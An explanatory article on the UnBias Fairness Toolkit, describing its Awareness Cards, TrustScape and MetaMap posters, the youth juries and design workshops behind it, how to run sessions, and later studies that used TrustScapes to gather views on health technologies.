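# The UnBias Fairness Toolkit and Elvira Perez Vallejos's work on public discussion of algorithms

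## Why the toolkit was made and who made it

The UnBias Fairness Toolkit is a free set of printed materials for group discussions about how algorithms treat people. Giles Lane, of the London creative studio Proboscis, designed it for UnBias, a British university research project, which released it in September 2018. Anyone can download and print it under a Creative Commons licence that allows non-commercial copying and adaptation. UnBias lists five parts:

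- The Handbook gives an overview of the other parts and explains how to get started.
- The Awareness Cards are a deck of 63 cards for discussing how algorithms use data and how they can be unfair.
- The TrustScape is a poster on which people set out a concern about the online world and what they want done about it.
- The MetaMap is a poster on which companies, regulators, officials or researchers reply to a TrustScape.
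- The Value Perception Worksheets are two forms, one for participants and one for people in industry, for assessing what they got from using the toolkit.

An algorithm is a set of step-by-step instructions that a computer follows. The toolkit deals with algorithms that select, rank or decide things about people. Suppose an employer receives 500 applications for a job and uses an algorithm to rank them by how closely each applicant resembles the existing staff. If the staff are mostly men, women who would do the job just as well may be ranked lower. This is algorithmic bias, a pattern in an algorithm's results that treats some people or groups unfairly. It can occur without anyone intending it, and a rejected applicant would struggle to notice it because she sees only her own result.

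### The UnBias project

Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council funded UnBias, whose full title was "Emancipating Users Against Algorithmic Biases for a Trusted Digital Economy", from September 2016 to December 2018. According to UnBias' *About us*, the partners were research groups at the universities of Nottingham, Oxford and Edinburgh, and Proboscis worked alongside them. UnBias (2018) described the mission as producing recommendations and materials for design, regulation and education that would promote fairness in algorithmic systems. Nottingham led the work with teenagers. Edinburgh ran workshops and programming competitions on how designers trade one kind of fairness against another. Oxford observed people using online platforms and shared the policy work with Nottingham.

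The toolkit was part of the plan from early on. Horizon's *UnBias*, a project page from the Nottingham institute that hosted the research, begins with the complaint that people know little about how Amazon chooses the products it recommends or how Facebook decides which news to show. It describes a planned "fairness toolkit" that would be produced with help from young people and other stakeholders, meaning anyone with an interest in how a system works, such as users, developers, regulators or researchers. In bookleteer's *UnBias Fairness Toolkit Handbook* (2018), Proboscis described developing the toolkit as its role in a collaboration that went back to September 2016. The later work with young people shaped the toolkit's contents but doesn't explain why a toolkit was planned.

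One of the project's own results helps explain why materials for discussion made sense. The team ran two rounds of a survey that described a limited resource and offered five algorithms for sharing it out. Participants picked the one they liked most and the one they liked least. UnBias reported no consensus, with both choices spread across all five algorithms. Everyone wanted a fair algorithm, but some took that to mean roughly equal shares, others making as many people as possible happy, and others giving people what they deserved. Small changes to the scenario changed the answers, and participants found it much easier to say what was unfair than what was fair. Given these results, a checklist for fairness would be hard to write, and getting people to argue about cases seems more useful.

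Elvira Perez Vallejos was a Senior Research Fellow at Nottingham and a Co-Investigator on the project, one of the researchers responsible for the grant. Her colleague Ansgar Koene held the same two titles and concentrated on policy recommendations. She had researched speech and hearing, and then clinical communication and mental health, including the language people use on websites that promote young people's mental health. Her published work for UnBias centres on the youth juries, the discussion groups that Nottingham ran. She also took the project's work to other audiences. Horizon's *UnBias* (2019) records her talk on technology for mental health and her attendance at a House of Lords event on children's rights in the digital environment.

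Lane designed the toolkit. In the acknowledgements to a later booklet for facilitators (the teachers, youth workers or researchers who run sessions), UnBias (2019) thanked him as the person who "conceived, created and designed" it. It also credited Alex Murdoch with devising the exercises on the cards, which draw on improvisational theatre, and Alice Angus with the illustrations. Science Gallery London's *UnBias Fairness Toolkit* gives the same credits and also lists contributions from young people, stakeholders and the UnBias team, which includes Perez Vallejos.

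### The youth juries

A youth jury is a guided group discussion in which young people consider scenarios and make recommendations about the internet. Perez Vallejos had worked on the method before UnBias began, and the project adapted it for discussing algorithms. The sessions lasted two hours and were meant for 13- to 17-year-olds, though a few participants were younger or older.

The first wave, in early 2017, consisted of 14 juries with 144 participants. *A call to action*, a 2024 paper by Portillo, Dowthwaite and six others, including Perez Vallejos, describes the sessions. Participants first filled in a multiple-choice questionnaire about their knowledge and opinions. A facilitator then used slides to explain what an algorithm is and took the group through three topics. The first was personalisation, including "filter bubbles", where a system shows people only what they already like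 or agree with. The second was fake news and how search results and autocomplete suggestions can become biased. For the third, participants acted as jurors in a hypothetical legal case in which an algorithm's result had harmed someone. Throughout, the facilitator asked what they would like to see changed, and the session ended with a second questionnaire.

Feedback on this format led the team to try one that relied less on slides. *UnBias Youth Juries* (Dowthwaite, Creswick and colleagues, 2018) reports on a pilot with interactive tasks. The team also recruited an advisory group of four people aged 16 to 18, who met the researchers in a café. UnBias credits the group with some specific changes. Its members wanted more explanation at the start so that they would feel able to give an opinion later, and they helped devise a task about data as currency and another about each person's filter bubble.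 Some of the original juries' scenarios had ended in a vote on the fair outcome, which the team dropped because people in small groups were embarrassed to show their choices to everyone else.

The second wave ran until April 2018. *Youth Juries* (2018), UnBias' report for the participants, counts 27 sessions over the two waves, while Portillo and colleagues analyse 25 sessions with 260 participants. The two pilot sessions probably explain the difference.

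The participants' recommendations were fairly consistent across the two waves:

- They wanted terms and conditions that were shorter and simpler, with a summary of the main points at the top.
- They wanted control over the algorithms themselves, including the ability to switch them off or adjust them.
- Many wanted tighter regulation of advertising, algorithms and fake news.
- Many wanted schools to teach how algorithms work and what effects they have.

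Most of them, however, thought it would not help for companies to publish their code, a remedy often suggested in debates about transparency. One participant said that "realistically 95% of people aren't going to even know what it means". Some also doubted whether regulation could work, since people disagree about what is ethical.

UnBias reported that 84.3% of jurors agreed that they wanted more control over their personal data, 44.8% agreed that young people would be listened to about the internet they want, and 93.8% came up with at least some ideas for improving the internet. These figures should be read with care because the team recruited mainly through schools in the English Midlands, and the facilitators showed participants examples of algorithms going wrong before asking what should change. The teenagers made their recommendations after a guided discussion of the problems, and teenagers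 who had not had one might answer a survey differently.

*Young people's policy recommendations on algorithm fairness* (2017), by Perez Vallejos, Koene, Virginia Portillo, Liz Dowthwaite and Monica Cano, set out to bring children and young people "to the front line" of the debate about children's digital rights. It focused on one right, to know how algorithms shape the web and affect its users, and used the juries to record how young people deliberated about it. In the preliminary results, participants wanted to know more about algorithms, and wanted more transparency, more options and more control over how algorithms use their data.

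The same five researchers, with Helen Creswick as lead author and the philosopher Christopher Woodard, gave a fuller argument in 2019. *They don't really listen to people* starts from well-being and autonomy. It argues that online services are so much a part of young people's lives that access to them affects how well those lives go, and that nobody can use a service autonomously without understanding its terms. The terms therefore have to be comprehensible to young people. A company could achieve that by hiring a good editor, but the paper gives two reasons for consulting young people as well. Adults easily misjudge what is clear to someone else, so the practical way to find out is to ask. And if adults don't ask because they assume young people have nothing useful to say, they may commit testimonial injustice, which means giving someone's word less credibility than it deserves out of prejudice.

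The researchers acknowledge the objection that such exercises can turn into tokenism, with adults steering young people's views towards a preset agenda. The objection applies to the juries to some degree, because the researchers chose the topics.

In the transcripts, many jurors also said they accepted terms they did not understand because they wanted to use the site ("I just tick it anyway"). A minority said that people don't want to know what the terms say, because their friends are on the site and they will join regardless. If that is right, clearer terms would leave much of the problem in place. Young people would still lack a realistic way to refuse or change the terms, and even a well-informed individual can't do much about that.

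### Designing the toolkit with young people

The juries were one source of ideas for the toolkit. Lane also ran a separate series of workshops to design it. *TrustScapes* (2023) describes these workshops. Sachiyo Ito-Jaeger wrote the paper with Lane, Dowthwaite, Helena Webb, Menisha Patel, Mat Rawsthorne, Portillo, Marina Jirotka and Perez Vallejos.

Three groups took part: 20 pupils from an all-girls school in inner London, 12 from a mixed school in Greater London, and five young women at a community centre who were not in employment, education or training. The pupils were aged 12 to 17 and the women 16 to 22. The team found all three groups through personal contacts or existing research relationships, so they are not a representative sample of young people. This matters less for design work than for a survey, but it limits what anyone can conclude from how the groups behaved.

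Each group attended two workshops of two hours each, which Lane led with two or three researchers. In the first, on awareness, the participants built a large mind map of the devices and apps they used and what they did online. They then added what they understood by "algorithm", how they might be affected by algorithms and the data behind them, and why young people might need to know. In the second, on empowerment, or what people could do when they met bias, the groups used the same mapping technique to work out what a TrustScape might look like, and suggested keywords and pictures for it.

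Lane also led a three-and-a-half-hour workshop for stakeholders, including academics and people from technology companies and civil society organisations. He showed them early designs and asked what the toolkit could offer them. This group mattered because people like them would be needed to fill in the MetaMap.

The facilitators noticed a certain fatalism among the young people. Many felt that they could not change how technology treated them, and they seemed isolated in this. They knew very little about their rights or how the law protects them against big companies. They often felt that nobody listened to them, even though platforms and retailers aimed some of their most aggressive marketing at them. Many found it hard to say what they felt about the online world or what could be better. They opened up once they realised that there were "no stupid questions" and that the adults wanted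 to hear their answers. It also helped that the facilitators recorded what they said with stickers and drawings.

These are the team's reflections, and nobody outside the team can check them against the data, because the consent forms allowed only project members to see the recordings and worksheets. The paper therefore describes the procedure and the facilitators' impressions but reports no analysis of what participants said. The toolkit's designer is also one of the authors. The juries give the main point some independent support, because Creswick and colleagues coded full transcripts from different groups and found the same powerlessness. The observation about legal rights depends more on the facilitators' word.

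These impressions clearly affected the design, whatever their weight as evidence about young people. Lane made a simple poster with open prompts for people who found it hard to put a complaint into words. He and Angus reduced the workshop suggestions to sets of keywords and sketches that participants could print as stickers and use alongside their own drawings. A session had to fit into one and a half to two hours so that a school or youth group could manage it. It also had to work without anyone from UnBias in the room, so the team wrote a Handbook with background, guides to each tool and links to further information. The Handbook was the last part of the toolkit to be finished.

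### Civic thinking

In *UnBias Fairness Toolkit*, the post announcing the release, Koene (2018) said the tools were for "civic thinking" as well as critical thinking. Critical thinking here means judging a technology as an individual, for example by asking whether a search result is reliable or whether to give an app your location. Civic thinking means imagining changes together, as a public, which Koene contrasted with the "individual atomising effect" that such technologies often have. The job applicant in the earlier example shows why this might matter. On her own, she can't tell whether her one rejection was fair. If she compares notes with other applicants, they may start to see a pattern and can then ask for something to be done about it.

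The three main tools are used in sequence. A group first uses the Awareness Cards to learn how algorithms use data and where unfairness can come in. Its members then make a TrustScape, a poster that states a concern and what they want done about it. UnBias planned to share images of the posters on its website and social media accounts, where people in industry, government or research could choose one and respond to it on a MetaMap. It would also publish the replies. UnBias presented this exchange as a way to show young people that taking part was worthwhile, because someone had listened and replied.

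This addresses the complaint from the juries and workshops more directly than a lesson about algorithms would. It also makes the toolkit depend on people whom neither Lane nor the researchers could direct. A teacher can run a session with the cards at any time, but a MetaMap needs a company or regulator willing to reply.

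## Running a discussion with the Awareness Cards

Group leaders who don't want to print the Awareness Cards can order a deck at cost price from a print-on-demand company. The free download includes a leaflet with suggestions for lessons and workshops. UnBias later added a Facilitator Booklet with games, session plans and advice. Horizon CDT's *UnBias Awareness Cards* (2019), a notice from a doctoral training centre at Nottingham, announced the booklet in July 2019.

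By then the team had widened the audience for the cards. *User testing of ‘fairness toolkit’ to address algorithmic bias*, a University of Oxford advertisement for a student project during the toolkit's development, describes cards for secondary school pupils aged roughly 12 to 17. For the booklet, the Nottingham team tried the finished deck with teenagers and three groups of adults, and worked out new games with them.

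### The eight suits

The deck has eight suits, which UnBias describes as follows:

| Suit | Cards | Contents and use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Glossary | 1 | A simple definition of an algorithm |
| Data | 12 | Types of data that people may share with platforms and websites |
| Example | 12 | Real cases that relate to algorithmic bias |
| Rights | 8 | Legal rights that people in the UK have online and offline |
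| Values | 10 | Values and motives that might affect how someone creates or uses an algorithm |
| Factors | 4 | Things that might influence a decision, whether a person or an algorithm makes it |
| Process | 8 | Tasks in which a group plays the part of an algorithm and works out its inputs, steps and consequences |
| Exercise | 8 | Group activities, including role play, about bias, trust, unfairness and discrimination |

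These add up to 63 cards, the same number as in Make Playing Cards' listing for the printed deck, *UnBias Awareness Cards Set*. Koene gave the number as 64 in an early description of the toolkit, but a facilitator who counts 63 has the whole deck. The cards are 89 by 146 millimetres, about the size of a postcard.

A Data card has a title, such as "Location" or "Personal Information", above a list of more specific items. The Values cards have the same layout. The youth juries used a different set of "data cards". Dowthwaite, Creswick and colleagues, in *It's Your Private Information. It's Your Life*, describe 45 laminated cards with a single type of data on each.

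The eight rights on the Rights cards may not all apply outside the UK, so a facilitator with a group elsewhere would have to check which ones do.

### Building an algorithm with a Process card

The Process cards are a good place to start because a group usually needs most of the other suits to complete one. UnBias recommends splitting participants into groups of four or five, each with its own pack, a large sheet of paper and some sticky notes. A class of 30 would need six or seven packs.

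The instructions differ slightly from card to card. For sessions with several groups, UnBias suggests that everyone follow the same steps:

1. **Set the scenario.** The group chooses a Process card and decides what the algorithm does and why. A couple of Values cards can supply the motive.
2. **Name the target audience.** The group discusses which people the algorithm would target or prioritise. Some scenarios don't need this step.
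3. **Pick the relevant data.** Someone deals out all the Data cards, and the group lists every item that might be useful. Each item on a card counts separately, so a group can take one and leave the rest.
4. **Choose the three vital types.** From its list, the group picks the three types of data that the algorithm can't do without.
5. **Add five secondary types.** These would help the algorithm make its decision, but it could manage without them.
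6. **Challenge the result.** The group uses the Rights, Factors and remaining Values cards to criticise what it has built.

UnBias illustrates the first step with the "Spread a rumour" card. Suppose the rumour is that a high street store may have to close. A group with the Values cards "Tradition" and "Affiliation & Belonging" might spread it as part of a campaign to save the high street. A group with "Commerce" and "Power" might spread the same rumour so that people go to a different shop or buy online.

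The example in the booklet ends there, but the difference in motive would affect every later step. The campaigners would probably want to reach residents who already shop in town and would be sorry to see the store close. Their three vital types of data might be home address, past purchases and membership of local groups. A rival retailer would look for customers it could tempt away, so it might choose past purchases, online browsing and income. Both algorithms would also miss some people. For example, there would be little data on someone who has just moved to the town and pays in cash, so the campaign might never reach her even if she cares about the high street.

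In the last step, the group uses the Factors cards to consider how it would justify its actions as fair and trustworthy, and whether the algorithm discriminates against anyone. It uses the Rights cards to consider which rights it has to respect and which it might violate, and the remaining Values cards to consider whether someone with conflicting values could use the algorithm for another purpose. The campaigners would have to admit that the rival retailer could use their list of the store's loyal customers for its own purposes.

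This procedure shows clearly that the choice of data depends on what someone wants the algorithm to do, but it explains less well how an algorithm gets from data to a result. The participants never run their algorithm on anyone, so they can't discover a bias that nobody intended, such as the one in the earlier hiring example. They might conclude that an algorithm is unfair only when someone has a bad motive. A facilitator can correct this by following the exercise with an Example card, or by asking a group with the "Hiring Staff" card what its algorithm would learn from the company's past hires.

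### Two of the games

The booklet contains 14 games, counting three versions of "Snap!" separately. UnBias grades them as starter, simple, intermediate or advanced, and lists the suits and number of players for each.

"Playing the Algorithm!" is an advanced game for two to four people that turns the Process card procedure into a contest. Each player builds a separate algorithm for the same purpose. The group first picks one Process card and two Values cards and agrees on a theme. In the booklet's example, "Spread a Rumour", "Tradition" and "Commerce" lead to the theme "Millennials are killing the music industry".

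The players then lay out the 12 Data cards and take turns choosing the ones that would help their algorithm serve the theme, until they have shared out the whole suit. Two players end up with six cards each, three with four, and four with three. Since nobody can pass, the last few cards chosen may be data that nobody particularly wanted.

Next, the group turns over three random Rights cards, one at a time. After each one, the players look through everyone's Data cards for any that conflict with that right, and argue over whether the owner should lose them. If "Disability Rights" comes up first, for instance, the player with "Health Records" may have to give that card up. In a three-player game, she would then have three Data cards left.

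She can defend the card, though, and might have a case. An employer may need to know about a disability to make the adjustments an employee is entitled to, so the use matters as much as the type of data. Using health records to spread a rumour about the music industry would be harder to defend. UnBias wants the facilitator to encourage players to consider which data would make their algorithm unlawful. This is a lot to expect of a youth worker without legal training, so it is safer to treat the result as the group's opinion than as a statement of the law.

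The game ends with a debate about whose algorithm is best. The rules don't define "best", so players may disagree over whether it means spreading the rumour most effectively or doing the least harm. If the facilitator settles this in advance, the debate will probably be shorter and less interesting.

The simplest version of "Snap!" needs much less explanation. Two to six players share out the Data, Values, Rights and Factors cards and take turns placing one face up on a pile. Anyone can shout "Snap!" and put a hand on the pile, but then has to explain a link between the two cards. A player who sees "Location" next to "Commerce" might say that a shop could send offers to people nearby. If the facilitator accepts the link, the player sets the pair aside and adds the rest of the pile to their hand. If not, the other players divide the pile. The player with the most pairs wins.

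Players can find some link between almost any two of these cards, so the game depends heavily on how strictly the facilitator judges the links. UnBias offers a variation in which another player can challenge with a better link, which gives people a reason to listen to each other's explanations. In the harder versions, players link cards to Example cards, which ties the game to real cases. "Snap!" still mainly helps people get to know the deck. Players practise making connections quickly and have little time to consider whether a use of data is fair.

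### Choosing activities for a group

UnBias sets out three session plans for groups of different ability. Each starts with a warm-up such as "The Data Game", in which everyone names something they do online, then a website or app for one of those activities, and then a piece of data that it receives. Participants don't have to stick to the activity or site they suggested. This probably makes it easier for shy people to take part, since they can talk about Amazon and bank details without discussing their own shopping.

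| Group | Games after the warm-up | What players do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beginner | "Four of a Kind", then the simple "Snap!" | Collect sets of cards by giving examples of data or values, then link pairs of cards |
| Intermediate | "The Deciding Factor", then "Algo" or "Trumps" or both | Justify how their cards relate to a Factors card, then to a Process or Example card |
| Advanced | The advanced "Snap!", then "Playing the Algorithm!" | Link cards to a real case, then build and defend an algorithm |

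Unlike most of the others, "Trumps" doesn't need a winner. The facilitator reads out an Example card, and the players take turns explaining how one of their cards is relevant to it, with help from the other players if they get stuck. It could suit a group that wants to discuss a case in some depth without first learning complicated rules.

Age also affects the choice. The team found that school groups preferred quick games with a winner. Young adults related best to the Process cards "Going to University" and "Hiring Staff", and older adults to "Offering a Loan" and "Selling Insurance". UnBias recommends "The Motivation Game" mainly for people over 60. In it, players use the Values cards to talk about why they go online. A facilitator who doesn't know the group in advance could start with a Process card, since all the age groups enjoyed these.

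The Exercise cards need more thought because they involve role play and improvisation about prejudice and trust in everyday life, and the activities don't mention algorithms. They are meant to help people notice their own assumptions, so that they can more easily see how programmers might build similar ones into a system. UnBias cautions that some of these cards may not suit older groups or people who are reluctant to take an active part. An Example card and a discussion would be better for them. Exercise cards also seem unsuited to short sessions, because the facilitator needs time afterwards to connect the role play to algorithms.

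UnBias expects the discussion after an exercise to turn to context, changing one's mind and holding contradictory opinions, "none of which an algorithm can consider". That claim is too strong, because developers can revise an algorithm when circumstances change, and many current AI systems take a good deal of context into account. A facilitator would do better to ask the group to debate it.

UnBias recommends two sessions rather than one, where possible, for people who need longer to get used to the cards, especially if the idea of an algorithm is new to them. A group could use the first session for a warm-up and a simple game, and leave the Process cards for the second. The cards can also form part of a longer programme, and UnBias Youth Juries suggests using them in a jury session.

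### Common problems

Some participants found words on the cards difficult. UnBias advises facilitators to study the suits they plan to use, introduce them clearly and stay nearby to explain terms. An Example card can help with the introduction by giving people a specific case to think about. The game "Don't Say It!" may also help. Players have 60 seconds to get their team to guess a card's title by describing it without using the words on the card. One participant said the game helped with learning terminology, although it could frustrate people who don't yet understand the words.

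A discussion of prejudice can also become hurtful. UnBias recommends that facilitators know exactly what an Exercise card involves before they use it, and consider setting ground rules about the kinds of statements people may make. The booklet contains no sample rules and no advice on what to do if someone breaks them. A teacher will probably have a school policy to follow, but a volunteer running a session in a library may not, and could reasonably leave the Exercise cards out.

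The most likely mistake is planning too much. The team found that introducing the cards, playing one or two games or exercises, and discussing them filled a two-hour workshop with older adults. Each of the three session plans has a warm-up and at least two games, and UnBias gives no timings for them. A facilitator with an hour-long lesson would have to drop something, and it makes sense to drop a game rather than the discussion, because a group that doesn't talk about the games learns little beyond their rules. UnBias points out that choosing the scenario for a Process card beforehand also saves time.

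### The workshops behind the booklet

This advice comes from eight workshops that the Nottingham team ran with a further research council grant. The team held two for each of four age groups: 13 to 17, 18 to 29, 30 to 50, and over 65. People between 51 and 64 had no group. Participants tried the cards, gave feedback and helped devise games, and the team put a selection of the games into the booklet.

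Horizon's team recruited the 18-to-29 group with a notice titled *Do you want to know more about issues of online fairness?* They asked volunteers to attend both workshops, which were held two weeks apart on Wednesday afternoons at the university. Each lasted about two hours, and participants received a £20 voucher. People who answer such a notice are likely to be interested in the subject already, and many people with jobs would find it hard to attend at that time.

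The team used questionnaires to find out how much participants felt they had learned. Participants rated their own knowledge of four subjects, before and after the card activities:

- how companies collect and use their data online
- what rights they have when they use online services
- what algorithms are and how they work
- issues of fairness and bias online

The scale ran from 1 (no knowledge) to 7 (expert). Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that they had enjoyed using the cards, had learned a lot, and found the cards useful for encouraging debate and raising awareness. UnBias reported that self-rated knowledge increased and concluded that the cards were "well received, and effective as educational materials". It published the ratings as two graphs, without stating the averages in the text or giving separate results for each age group.

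The feedback is reasonable evidence that the participants liked the cards, but the claim that the cards are effective educational materials needs more support. The booklet doesn't give the number of participants, so readers can't tell whether the graphs represent 20 people or 100, or how much a few enthusiastic participants might have affected the result.

The team also did not test what participants knew. Someone who has spent four hours discussing algorithms with friendly researchers may well rate her knowledge higher, even if she could not explain how a lender might use her data. Someone else may learn enough to see how much she had missed, and lower her rating from 5 to 4. A short quiz before and after would have helped to separate knowledge from confidence.

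There was also no comparison group. Volunteers who discussed the same subjects for the same time using slides or a newspaper article might have raised their ratings just as much. This matters for a teacher deciding whether to print a deck, since the alternative is usually some other lesson on the subject.

The participants were also helping to invent games, which is not what the booklet recommends, and designing a game about data rights may teach people more than playing it. UnBias reports no trial in which new groups followed the finished session plans with a facilitator from outside the team. It reports no follow-up either, so the ratings can't show whether participants remembered anything a month later or changed what they did online.

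## Recording concerns with TrustScapes and replying with MetaMaps

A TrustScape has four sections, each with its own prompt. Ito-Jaeger and colleagues give the wording in their TrustScapes paper, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Describe an experience of online bias, unfairness or untrustworthiness that you have had or that worries you.
2. Illustrate what is important to you about it.
3. How do you think companies and authorities are dealing with such issues?
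4. Ideally, what would you like to see done?

Suppose a 14-year-old watches one video about losing weight and the app then recommends dozens more. She could describe this in the first section. In the second, she might draw herself surrounded by phones and write that she couldn't make it stop. In the third, she might mention a "not interested" button that made no difference. In the last, she might ask for a button that clears everything the app has inferred about her.

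Teenagers will probably find the question about companies and authorities the hardest, since those in the design workshops knew little about their rights or the law. A facilitator could hand out the Rights cards or let the group come back to the question later. The poster is still useful if the answer is incomplete, because a company or regulator can explain what it is doing better than a teenager can.

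A facilitator can print the keywords and sketches on ordinary office sticker sheets. The sketches cover ideas such as data leaks, digital surveillance and echo chambers, where people mostly hear views like their own. Participants can put the stickers on the poster, copy them or draw something else.

The stickers help people who can't find the right words, but they may also lead people to record concerns they didn't have. Someone who sees a sticker for surveillance may add it to her poster even though surveillance had never bothered her. None of the published studies compares posters made with and without stickers, so it's hard to know how often this happens.

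### The posters on the project site

UnBias published 14 TrustScapes, which it says users of the toolkit created and submitted. The first six went online on 28 August 2018, nine days before the toolkit's launch announcement, so they probably came from people who tried it during development. The other eight followed on 31 October. Helena Webb, a member of the UnBias team, posted and tagged them all.

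*TrustScape 003* (Webb, 2018) is a poster about online bullying. Webb also tagged it with "gossip", "anger", "violation", "deactivate", "right to removal" and "prevention". These tags fit the prompts quite well. Bullying and gossip are the experience, anger and violation are why it mattered, and removal and prevention are what the person wanted done. "Deactivate" is harder to place, since it could mean closing the victim's account or the bully's.

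The tags don't mention an algorithm. The prompts allow this because they cover untrustworthiness online in general, and a teenager may well care more about bullying than about recommendations. To discuss algorithms, a facilitator would have to ask what part the site played, for example whether it showed the gossip to more people because it was getting a lot of attention.

Other posters are closer to the project's main subject. The tags for *TrustScape 004* (Webb, 2018) include "data mining" and "exploitation", and those for *TRUSTSCAPE 014* (Webb, 2018) include "surveillance" and "personalised adverts". Another poster is tagged "forced consent", which recalls the jurors who accepted terms they had not understood. The site doesn't explain who made the posters or whether the team selected them, so they are better as examples for a group than as evidence of what young people worry about most.

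### Running a session

A TrustScape session takes one and a half to two hours. The steps below follow the in-person groups in the TrustScapes paper, together with the preparation that Ito-Jaeger and colleagues recommended afterwards:

1. **Send out the lists.** Participants receive the keywords and sketches in advance.
2. **Introduce everyone.** A short icebreaker is enough.
3. **Present the subject.** The facilitator gives some examples, explains any unfamiliar words or pictures, and takes questions.
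4. **Form small groups.** Each group has two to five people and one poster.
5. **Fill in the poster.** The group discusses the prompts and adds writing, drawings and stickers.
6. **Present the posters.** One person from each group explains its poster to everyone else.
7. **Discuss them together.** The whole room talks about what the groups have raised.

The researchers ran this in two hours, with a break after the first hour, but don't give timings for the individual steps. It seems sensible to keep the introductions and presentation to about 30 minutes and leave at least 45 for the posters. A group that has already used the Awareness Cards could skip most of the presentation.

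Each small group in the study had its own facilitator, which a teacher with 30 pupils can't provide. But the facilitators had little to explain and mainly made sure that everyone contributed and that somebody volunteered to present. A teacher could probably do this by walking between tables, although the participants were university students and other adults, who may need less supervision than 13-year-olds.

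One way to run a session online is to put the four prompts on a shared digital whiteboard, where participants add sticky notes during a video call. They can contribute without putting their names to every comment, and can come back later to add more. The software takes some time to learn. *Involving psychological therapy stakeholders in responsible research to develop an automated feedback tool* (Andrews, Rawsthorne and colleagues, 2022) describes giving each participant a one-to-one lesson beforehand. Some participants still thought that a conversation without the whiteboard would have been more personal.

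Alternatively, people can work on paper at home. Ito-Jaeger, Perez Vallejos and colleagues (2023), in *Young People’s Trust in Cocreated Web-Based Resources to Promote Mental Health Literacy*, emailed the worksheet, keywords and sketches to participants a week before a Zoom call. The group discussed the subject first. Each person then filled in a worksheet alone, presented it to the others and emailed it to the moderator. This produces one TrustScape per person instead of one per group, so a quiet participant's concerns are less likely to go unrecorded.

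### Tests during development

The UnBias team tried a nearly finished version of the toolkit with stakeholders, and tested the TrustScape with two groups of young people who had not helped to design it. One was a small group of undergraduates in London. The other belonged to an advisory group for the project, aged 13 to 17. (The advisory group for the youth juries was aged 16 to 18, so this may have been a different one.)

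According to Ito-Jaeger and colleagues, both groups understood the instructions easily, started work quickly and were keen to talk about their experiences afterwards. The team changed a few keywords that some people did not know. The paper also mentions "anecdotal evidence" that the TrustScape helped young people express their concerns and gave them the confidence to present ideas.

The pilot is encouraging, but the paper doesn't report how many young people took part or include any examples of what they made. The pilot is also the only published test of the finished prompts with teenagers on the subject the tool was designed for, their own experience of being online.

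### Four later studies

Researchers later used TrustScapes to find out what people thought of particular health technologies:

| Subject | Participants | Sessions | Who filled in each TrustScape |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI chatbots for mental health | 20 service users, computer scientists and medical students | In person, 2 hours each | A small mixed group |
| AI in health apps | 34 advisers, including app reviewers, clinicians, patients and regulators | Seven online workshops, 2 hours each | Everyone in the workshop |
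| The website What's Up With Everyone | 30 people aged 17 to 21 | Six online groups, 1.5 hours each | Each person alone |
| Automated feedback for therapists | Nine patients, carers, therapists, trainers and service managers | The first of three online workshops | People with the same role |

The TrustScapes paper covers the chatbot and health-app studies. Perez Vallejos is an author of that paper and of the website study, but not of the work on feedback for therapists. Lane is an author only of the TrustScapes paper.

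Participants discussed chatbots that monitor a user's mood and offer self-help advice. The researchers used thematic analysis, coding what people wrote on the worksheets or said in the recordings and grouping the codes into themes. Two of the three main themes were how people interact with a machine, and safety and privacy. A mental health nursing student worried that a chatbot might isolate people with depression when they needed help to get out and see others. A service user found the sale of data upsetting because it turned emotions into "commodities". A medical student contrasted health records, which only certain staff can open, with a company where an office worker on the other side of the world might read a patient's messages.

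The researchers stopped after two focus groups because the major trends seemed clear. Two groups recruited through a single university are a small basis for deciding that nothing important was missing. The mixture of people seems to have been the best part of the sessions. Medical students valued hearing from service users, and the computer scientists valued hearing what worried future doctors and patients. Ito-Jaeger, Lane and colleagues (2023) deposited the posters in Nottingham's data archive as *TrustScapes worksheets*, and anyone can look at them there.

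In these workshops, the facilitators asked participants to name the worst things that could happen with AI in health apps and suggest how to avoid them. They had planned separate workshops for each type of adviser, but participants preferred a mixture. Ito-Jaeger and colleagues describe the procedure and what they learned about running it, but report no findings about the apps. They give an average of six people per workshop, but they also report 34 people in seven workshops, which averages just under five unless some people attended more than once.

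What's Up With Everyone is a mental health website with short animated films, made with the studio Aardman and a group of young people. The researchers recruited a different group to find out whether they trusted the site, and reworded the worksheet's prompts for this purpose. Participants described something untrustworthy that concerned them. They considered what "us" (the website's team) should do, rather than what companies and authorities were doing. The second half of the worksheet therefore contained two requests for suggestions, one more realistic than the other.

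Participants trusted the site's professional design and the logos of the institutions behind it, but some wanted the logos to be easier to find. They were less happy about privacy. One participant worried that the site would use their location and might one day sell the data, and illustrated this with a drawing of a person and a computer. The same participant asked for a choice of cookies (small files that websites use to recognise visitors) and both a short and a long privacy policy. Others wanted a way to hide the page quickly when a relative walked past.

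One complaint led the team to change the design of the cookie buttons. The button to allow cookies was black and the one to decline them was white, which drew people towards accepting, and participants wanted the two to look alike. Ito-Jaeger and colleagues acknowledge that they held the groups only after promoting the site to the public, and recommend leaving time for changes before a launch. They also had trouble recruiting men, and 22 of the 30 participants were women.

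The ExTRAPPOLATE project was developing a system that would analyse the transcript of a therapy session and suggest how the therapist could improve. Andrews and colleagues adapted all four prompts for this system and gave them separately to people in each role. Patients and carers wondered whether the system would "hijack the therapy" and whether they would see its results. Therapists asked if it would work with different kinds of therapy and with patients of different ages and ethnicities. Trainers doubted that it could pick up the nuances of a session, and service managers wanted rules for its use to be set in advance.

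After a second workshop, where participants discussed drawings of the proposed screens, the team announced five main changes. For example, therapists would no longer have to check the system's coding of every line, and the system would estimate a patient's chance of "improvement" instead of "recovery". The researchers consider the TrustScape effective for anticipating problems, and it did produce a useful list. But participants raised the objections behind several of the changes, including these two, in the second workshop, when they had something specific to criticise. A facilitator with a real product to discuss might therefore want to show people a screen before asking for concerns.

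All four studies concern health technology, and most of the participants were adults. Even in the website study, the youngest were 17. Three of the studies dealt largely with systems that participants had to imagine, whereas a teenager filling in the original poster can draw on her own recent experience. Researchers ran every session, although Lane designed the tool to work without them. The studies are good evidence that TrustScapes can structure a focus group about a new product, but much weaker evidence about what happens when a teacher gives the poster to a class.

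### Sparse posters and long lists

The most common problem is that people don't write enough. In the chatbot study, some worksheets contained so little that the researchers also had to analyse the transcripts, which takes a long time. They suggest that people either ran out of time or felt they had already made their point aloud. They recommend allowing enough time and providing the keywords and sketches as ready-made stickers.

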